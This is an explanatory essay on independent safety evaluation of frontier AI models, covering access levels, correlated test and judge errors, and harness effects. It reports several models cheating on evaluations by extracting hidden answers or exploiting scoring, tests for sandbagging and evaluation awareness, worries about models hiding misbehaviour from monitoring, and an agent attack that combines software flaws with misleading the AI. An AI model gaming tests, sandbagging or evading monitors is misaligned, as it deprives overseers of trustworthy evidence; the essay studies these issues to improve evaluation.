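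### Other expertise and harder targets

Experts from another field may see that two weaknesses that look harmless separately are dangerous together. In July 2025 CAISI, the American government's evaluation centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team combined specialists in cybersecurity and AI agent security. They found two new software vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using them. Later they combined the vulnerabilities with a way of misleading the AI itself, and the whole attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

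A conventional security team might well have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a team that only tested how the model responds to text would probably not have looked for them. The mixed team was therefore useful. OpenAI had also tested the product internally, but it does not explain why those tests missed the flaws, so we can't conclude that it lacked the same skills.

OpenAI has also used outside experts in a less independent way. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Although OpenAI chose the question, the experts chose the tasks, which brought in workflows that a fixed list of questions might leave out. But the novice scores were the experts' guesses, and experts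 can easily forget which steps beginners find hard.

Outsiders also try to break a model's safeguards, and if they succeed, a protection that the developer considered adequate is weaker than it thought.

An evaluator can also build a harder target. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network with modern defences and, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had an objective but no hints, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. A test with a planted route mainly measures whether a model can find and follow that route, so an evaluator who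 used only such tests could not have known whether the model could succeed without one.

The time limit on each run also mattered, because GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator who stopped each run after a day would have recorded most of its successes as failures.

### Tests the developer has not seen

Developers train their models on text that can include published test questions or close variants of them. They also choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, so a model can come to suit a familiar test without anyone cheating. OpenAI acknowledged the issue in the same change to Astra's system card, where it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. An outsider's private test protects better against this problem, because the developer never has the chance to adjust the model to it.

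In an early direct comparison in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the individual scores matter little now. The arrangement is still interesting because each model faced tests written by people who had no part in building it, and readers could compare the results with what its developer had reported. As competitors, the companies had good reason to look hard for failures, but each also stood to gain if the other looked careless, and each had to consider that the other was testing its models at the same time.

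CAISI has also tested models without needing the developer's cooperation. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it could run itself because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released the model's weights. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months older. The model fell furthest behind in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, but nearly matched the best American models in mathematics.

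Two of CAISI's nine tests were not public. *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), an article on the Russian news site takoekino.pro, claims that the gap was widest on those two. It reports nearly equal scores on a well-known public test of scientific reasoning, 90% for DeepSeek and 91% for Opus 4.6. The site is a weak source, but one would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests, or if the private tests happened to cover subjects in which the model is weak. To tell these apart, CAISI would need a public and a private test of the same ability at the same difficulty. Because the two private tests are secret, nobody outside CAISI can re-run them, although they matter most to the dispute.

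An evaluator that needs nothing from the developer can still have interests of its own. The Decoder thinks that CAISI, as part of the American government, probably has a political agenda. CAISI sees the gap between the two countries widening, but it has held fairly steady on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It was CAISI's latest evaluation of a Chinese model and covered only hacking. One of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete, working exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never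 reached the most serious level of exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models reached it on 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping.

In the second test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail three in a row about 73% of the time. A team with time for only three attempts would probably have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

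The comparison still depended on the American developers. The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which a closed model's developer normally has to arrange.

### METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

Evaluators of closed models usually have to work with whatever the developer gives them. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, METR could send the model requests for ten business days. METR (2026) asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR tried the model on five difficult tasks.

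One of these, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The speedrun suits an outside evaluator because it has a long public record of human results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two, through 82 recorded improvements. METR estimated from interviews and an AI model's estimates that each further 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour, though it considers this figure very uncertain.

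In earlier work, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on an already highly optimised record for training speed. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget below which the AI would achieve more than a human for the same money and above which it would achieve less. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. This kind of score can show small gains in research ability that a pass-or-fail task would miss, but it comes from one narrow problem with a clear measure of success, which much research lacks.

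METR stated that it was not trying to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment. People also use "dramatic acceleration" to refer to one of Anthropic's thresholds, so it is easy to miss that METR was answering its own version of the question. Even if METR had concluded that Opus 5.5 would not transform research at Anthropic, someone would still have had to check whether the company was following its own policies.

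METR called the evaluation preliminary. It drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its research staff, and that the company's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this.

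"Consistent" is a fairly weak word here, because the blogger thezvi recalls the system card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the true figure could then be below or above two. Six weeks later, after spending much longer inside the company, METR put the acceleration at 1.9. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took that result and Anthropic's policy together to mean that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

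The later figure included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so it does not prove the September evaluation wrong. The two projects could also answer different questions. Five tasks can show what a model is able to do, which bears on METR's first question. They show much less about how fast a company has been working, and METR needed the company's internal data for that.

### The access that independent methods need

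*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited access causes both false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability, and false positives, where the evaluator overestimates the danger. The paper divides access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has.

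False negatives have several causes. An evaluator who can test only the public version may not learn whether the model could have carried out a request that its safeguards blocked. Limits on the number of requests may prevent the evaluator from running a test enough times to get a reliable result. Without the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, an evaluator may mistake a refusal or deliberate underperformance for inability. OpenAI has given some evaluators the chain of thought for this reason, along with versions of its models that have fewer safeguards.

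False positives depend more on how much time and information the evaluator has. An evaluator who can rerun a test, debug it and ask how the developer set up the model is less likely to mistake a chance result for a real one. In METR's speedrun experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress. Only careful checking showed that their gains were random noise, and a team in a hurry could easily have published them as real.

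Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: send requests and read the output, sometimes including the chain of thought | minimal | a minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| Grey-box: also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | substantial | a release with a significant jump in capability |
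| White-box: see everything inside the model and train it further | comprehensive | a step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Each level of access allows methods that the previous one rules out. With word probabilities, an evaluator can see how close the model came to giving another answer, which makes a score less noisy than one based on single answers. An evaluator allowed to train the model further can check whether a little training brings out an ability that prompting did not. Time is a separate limit, because even full access is of little use if it lasts only a few days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that longer periods, which can exceed 20 business days, let evaluators design tests for the particular model.

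The three levels are based on published research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment in which similar teams tested the same model with different access. More access therefore plausibly means fewer errors, but this work does not measure how many fewer.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by giving controlled access to particular internals without handing over the model itself, and by using temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Company staff still have to set this up, often in the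 busy weeks before a release.

### How independent tests go wrong

A good test can take far longer to build than to run. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168 per attempt. The test still distinguishes this model from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cannot measure how much better the next model is, except perhaps by how quickly or cheaply that model finishes.

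Even a state institute needed help from the American security company SpecterOps to build the network and from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to review its security design. The Forum notes that few organisations can rigorously and securely assess the most advanced models, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

New tests also contain new mistakes. A wrongly configured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and nobody defended the network during the attack. These conditions make the models look more dangerous than they might be against a real company. However, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a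 larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Engadget reports that AISI regards the results as the models' minimum capabilities. This is reasonable for the network AISI built, but the results don't establish a minimum level of success against a well-defended company.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot tell in which direction its test is wrong. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual restrictions, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its harness. METR then ran its own suite of software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on METR's own harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and each choice gave a different time horizon:

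- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the model can complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

The first rule may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The last rule gives it credit for work it did not do. METR accepted none of the three as a robust measurement. Although it had its own tasks, tools and scoring, METR based one of its main conclusions partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully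 automate AI research.

The test still showed that the model cheated, a useful finding that a single score would have hidden. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of its own, which suggested it would notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, because that model might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour from the monitoring. METR says that checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

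## How much does a second passed test add if both tests can fail for the same reason?

Suppose the model from the opening example passes both the developer's test and an outside evaluator's. If the model is dangerous anyway, both tests have missed the danger. That will rarely happen when the tests fail for unrelated reasons. It is more likely when they can fail for the same reason, because whatever causes one to miss the danger may well cause the other to miss it too.

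### An invented example

Imagine a test that misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and never fails a safe one, and a second test that is equally good. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses among dangerous models. If *r* is 0, a miss by one test tells us nothing about the other. If *r* is 1, the two always miss the same models. When two events each have probability *m*, the probability that both happen is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). Here *m* is 0.2, so the probability that both tests miss a dangerous model is

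0.04 + 0.16*r*

Suppose also that 10% of models are dangerous. Of 1,000 models, all 900 safe ones pass the first test, and so do 20 of the 100 dangerous ones. After one pass, then, the chance that a model is dangerous is 20 in 920, or 2.2%. The effect of a second pass depends on the second test:

| Second test | Both tests miss a dangerous model | Chance of danger after two passes |
|---|---|---|
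| Equally good, *r* = 0 | 4% | 0.44% |
| Equally good, *r* = 0.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Near copy, *r* = 0.9 | 18.4% | 2.0% |
| Exact copy, *r* = 1 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Weaker, misses half the time, *r* = 0 | 10% | 1.1% |

The weaker test is more useful than the near copy, although it misses far more dangerous models when used alone. A second test helps by catching models that the first one missed, and the near copy misses 92% of those, while the weaker test misses 50%. Quality still matters, because a second test as good as the first does better than the weaker one as long as *r* is below about 0.38. An evaluator therefore doesn't need a method that has nothing in common with the developer's.

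The correlation can even be negative. If the evaluator designs a second test to cover the gaps in the developer's test, the two may miss the same model less often than they would if their misses were independent. At *r* = −0.25, they would never miss the same model.

The example ignores that real tests sometimes fail safe models, that danger comes in degrees, and that nobody knows what share of models is dangerous or how often a test misses one. Its biggest problem is that *r* is rarely known. To estimate it, an evaluator would need a collection of models known to be dangerous, including some that the tests missed. Even 20 such models would be too few. Two unrelated tests would have at least two misses in common about 19% of the time, while two tests with a correlation of 0.5 would have at most one in common about 29% of the time.

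Counting how often the tests agree doesn't help much either. In the example, two identical tests agree on 100% of models, but two unrelated tests still agree on 96.8%, because most models are safe and pass both. So if an evaluator reports 97% agreement with the developer, that tells us very little about whether their tests would miss the same danger.

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem. NASA's Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. They also found the arguments for assuming independence without experimental evidence too weak.

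### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers did measure joint failures where failure was more common. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Some supporters of the method also proposed testing software cheaply by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed. All these uses depend on separately written programs failing independently.

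Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, which the experimenters had rewritten after an earlier study exposed its ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

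Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

One program from Irvine failed on 97 of the million cases, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of those 97. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case.

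The faults help explain this. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not always on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form, 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and ordinary testing catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

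Combining versions still reduced failures. According to figures in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, groups of three versions failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. The individual rates imply that the groups would have failed about once in a million if failures had been independent, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly underestimated how often the groups failed.

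The reply was part of a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the problem was small, the testing was inadequate and the programming process was casual. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

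Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, which defeats a voting system just as a shared fault would. They also denied that their programs were poor, noting that each one failed on average only 0.07% of the time.

This is their own angry account of the quarrel, but a later experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part, supports them. It used 20 programs written at four universities and also found that failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on that experiment, explains that engineers had hoped for a different result because duplicating hardware works well. Hardware parts wear out independently, but software fails through faults in its design.

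Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and it doesn't give us a value of *r* for AI evaluations. It does show that separate work by separate people is not enough to make *r* zero. Knight and Leveson also noted that hardware designers look for causes that could make several components fail together, then change the design to remove those causes.

### When repeating one test can be better

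The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. The invented example shows the reasoning behind it. A pass is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. If the first test misses a dangerous model, a near copy of that test will probably miss it too, so a second pass is likely whether or not the model is safe. An unrelated test would have an 80% chance of catching the dangerous model. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) finds that the thesis holds in many formal models of scientific inference, but not all.

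Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, found an exception. When we don't know whether the instruments work, repeated positive results from one instrument can, under certain conditions, confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from several independent instruments.

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) assumes that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or completely useless. A reliable instrument always reports the truth, while a useless one has a fixed chance of giving a positive report, whatever the truth is. Suppose that this fixed chance is 20%, that the instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, that the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and that the instrument reports on it directly. One positive report raises the hypothesis's chance of being true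 to 69%. A second positive report raises it to 84% if it comes from another instrument of the same kind, but to 88% if it comes from the same instrument.

This is because a second positive report from the same instrument is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. A useless instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so seeing two raises the probability that this one is reliable from 20% to 76%. If it is reliable, the hypothesis must be true. With two separate instruments, each has reported only once, and the probability that a given one is reliable rises to only 46%.

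Their equations imply that one instrument is better whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) is greater than 1/2, which can't happen if *a* is 1/2 or more. A useless safety test is often one that passes nearly everything, so *a* is high for passes and a different test is better. The case where one instrument is better matters more for alarms. If a test rarely raises an alarm by accident but nobody is sure that it works, seeing the same alarm twice is good evidence that the test works. This gives evaluators a reason to repeat a test that gives a surprising result before they try another method.

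However, tests can also go wrong systematically. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased, although the result is more complicated when sources are only partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information in either of these models. Most flawed AI tests probably still provide some, since even a test with many broken tasks will catch some dangerous AI systems.

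Broken tasks and faulty harnesses resemble Claveau's biased sources more than a random instrument. The case for using different methods therefore looks fairly strong for passed tests, as long as the second test avoids the first one's faults.

### Shared benchmarks, software and instructions

Two tests that look different can still share a component. If the developer and the evaluator include the same public benchmark in their tests, its broken tasks and any leaked answers affect both results. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, whereas a familiar test of behaviour can make it look safer.

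Shared software carries a similar risk. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect, the UK institute's software. A fault in Inspect could now affect both organisations. METR re-evaluated models under the new set-up, which would help reveal any change in the scores.

In the same document, OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, and gives them specific guidance on elicitation. The shared tool and guidance make it more likely that OpenAI and the evaluator will overlook the same way of using the model. But OpenAI has a good reason to provide them, since weak elicitation can hide an ability. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as a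 task gets longer.

Suppose the developer's guidance halves each test's miss rate in the invented example, from 20% to 10%, but raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5. Both tests would then miss a dangerous model 5.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% before, because the loss of variety almost cancels the gain in quality. An evaluator can do better by running Codex first and then its own harness. OpenAI's wording allows this, since it describes Codex as a floor.

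Both tests can also fail because they give the model too small a budget for each attempt, which is easier to overlook. When the UK institute raised this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in its simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. If the developer and the evaluator had both stopped at 10 million, their results could have agreed closely and still been far too low.

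### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Several studies suggest that an evaluator who grades answers with a language model from a different company will avoid fewer of the developer's grading errors than one would expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that AI judges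 give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Later work converts such correlations into a count of "effective votes". If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers.

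| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The correct answers were set by a majority vote of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable opinions. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes on a different kind of task, so ambiguous sentences probably don't explain all of the shared errors.

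The last row of the table is the most relevant to current evaluations. Its three judges come from competing companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On the same data, judges from different companies were about as closely correlated as three of Google's Gemini models were, so replacing a judge from OpenAI with one from Anthropic may change very little.

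The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. As in the invented example, the choice is between a strong test that resembles the first and a weak one that doesn't, and here the better choice depended on the questions. On a general set, the three frontier judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote. A larger panel that included weak judges reached 91.5%, because the weak judges diluted the votes of strong ones that were nearly always right. On a safety set, where the frontier judges were wrong much more often, the weak judges helped, and the mixed panel reached 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the frontier judges alone.

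None of these studies measured the correlation between two complete safety evaluations. An evaluation combines many answers, so occasional grading errors may cancel out, but errors in the same direction will not. If the developer's judge and the evaluator's judge both mark down an unusual but workable method of attack, both evaluations will underestimate the model, however many answers they collect.

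Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. A safety evaluator could do this by asking human experts to grade a sample of the answers, including some on which the AI judges agreed, because checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that all the judges made.

### People with the same assumptions

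Evaluators may think like the developers, because many people in the field read the same research and expect the same few kinds of danger. If everyone assumes that only an expert could misuse a model for some purpose, nobody will test what a determined beginner can do with it.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely decide what outsiders assess and how people interpret the results, which gives independent evaluation a narrow purpose centred on the developer. It also argues that current proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and pay less attention to how people use AI in particular settings. The paper makes arguments about institutions but does not measure what evaluators overlook, and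 some of its authors belong to organisations that would like evaluation to be broader.

N-version programming provides more direct evidence, although from another field. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a programmer at Irvine with more than ten years of professional experience and a Virginia student with none wrote programs whose faults caused failures in the same cases. Their reply also mentions a later study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suspected that testers tend to make the same mistakes as programmers. If that is true of AI, an outside team may design new tasks and still leave out what the developer left out.

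Evaluators can make their tests less likely to fail for the same reason as the developer's by including people from another discipline, as CAISI did with its mixed team for ChatGPT Agent. They can also write down which dangers they consider possible before reading the developer's analysis.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can mislead both evaluators even if they have no tasks, software or assumptions in common. A model that recognises both tests may behave well in both and differently elsewhere.

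Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for one form of this, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can), as OpenAI's playbook describes. Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead the company to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task.

Apollo then read the model's written reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised it was being tested for alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 52% of the samples from the sandbagging condition and 0% of the comparison samples. This makes the good scores harder to interpret, since the model may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it saw what Apollo was testing.

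A warning that high scores will have bad consequences is itself a strong clue that the model is being tested. It may explain much of the difference between the two conditions, so the 52% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 recognises about half of all tests. The 0% doesn't prove that the model was unaware in the comparison, because a model can notice something without writing it down. Like Apollo, METR has seen signs of such awareness. It observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

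If awareness does change how a model behaves, adding more tests may not help much. Suppose that, in the invented example, half of each test's misses come from dangerous models that recognise every test and behave well in it, and the other half from unrelated flaws. Two tests would then both miss a dangerous model about 11% of the time, instead of 4%. A third test would lower this to just over 10%, and further tests could not bring it below 10%. To go lower, an evaluator would need evidence that the model doesn't recognise as a test, such as records of how it behaves in ordinary use.

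## When the evaluator and the developer get different results, how can the cause be found?

Suppose the evaluator in the opening example writes 100 tasks of its own, runs them on its own harness, and reports that the model solves 60% of them. The developer reported 48%, and its rules require stronger safeguards at 50%. The 12-point gap alone doesn't show who is wrong. The developer may have underrated the model. The evaluator's tasks may be easier, its harness may suit the model better, or it may have allowed a larger budget for each attempt. The two teams may also have counted success differently or tested different versions of the model, and some of the gap may be luck.

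### What the existing records can settle

The teams can start by comparing exactly what they tested, which requires no new runs. If one team tested the ordinary version of a model and the other tested a version without the usual restrictions, refusals alone could make the first team's score lower. In its playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget, as well as how many results refusals affected. A reader with two such reports can rule out several causes straight away.

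Differences in scoring are also fairly easy to find, because the teams can apply both scoring rules to the same transcripts. In METR's measurement of GPT-5.4, for example, the model's successes on software tasks at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had achieved some of them by exploiting the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. The model, tasks, harness and attempts were the same both times, so the scoring rule explains the whole difference.

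However, a gap that appears in the scoring can have its cause elsewhere. METR (2026) thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. Two teams with the same rule against cheating could therefore exclude very different numbers of attempts.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Results differ less by chance when the same tasks are run twice than when two different sets are run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

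Suppose the developer's 100 tasks divide in the same way, and the model has an even chance on each task in the mixed third. If the evaluator re-runs those tasks, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so chance would very rarely produce a gap of 12. If the evaluator uses 100 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, it may pick more of the tasks that the model always solves. This raises the standard deviation to about 7 points, and chance will produce a gap of at least 12 about one time in ten. A 12-point gap is therefore strong evidence of a real difference after a replication, but only weak evidence after a test with new tasks.

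METR has the model attempt each task six times, which reduces the effect of luck in the attempts but not in the choice of tasks. Its confidence intervals can still be very wide. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to calculate an upper limit. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". If a second team had estimated 6 hours or 40 hours, its result would not have contradicted METR's.

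### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the goal and how to reach it. It measures capability rather than safety, but it is useful for studying evaluation methods because ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran one model on the same games with two harnesses. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, not only on how many games it solves.

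On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its own Standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and it uses OpenAI's compaction feature to shorten long conversations.

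ARC Prize repeated the test with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Three of the six settings were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two headline figures differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, since the 62.7% result used maximum effort and the 99.9% result used high effort. When effort is the same, the gap is about 36 points at maximum and 45 at high. A bigger budget can't explain the gap, because the adapter runs cost less at every setting.

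The table also shows that the effect of one choice can depend on another. Going from no reasoning to maximum reasoning added 27.5 points with the Standard harness but about two with the adapter, partly because the adapter's score was already close to 100%. Someone who had used only the adapter might have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard result is for comparing models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter result shows how well Astra performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. If an evaluator wants to know what a capable person could do with the product, the adapter result is usually a better guide to the danger, because OpenAI's own products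 include these features.

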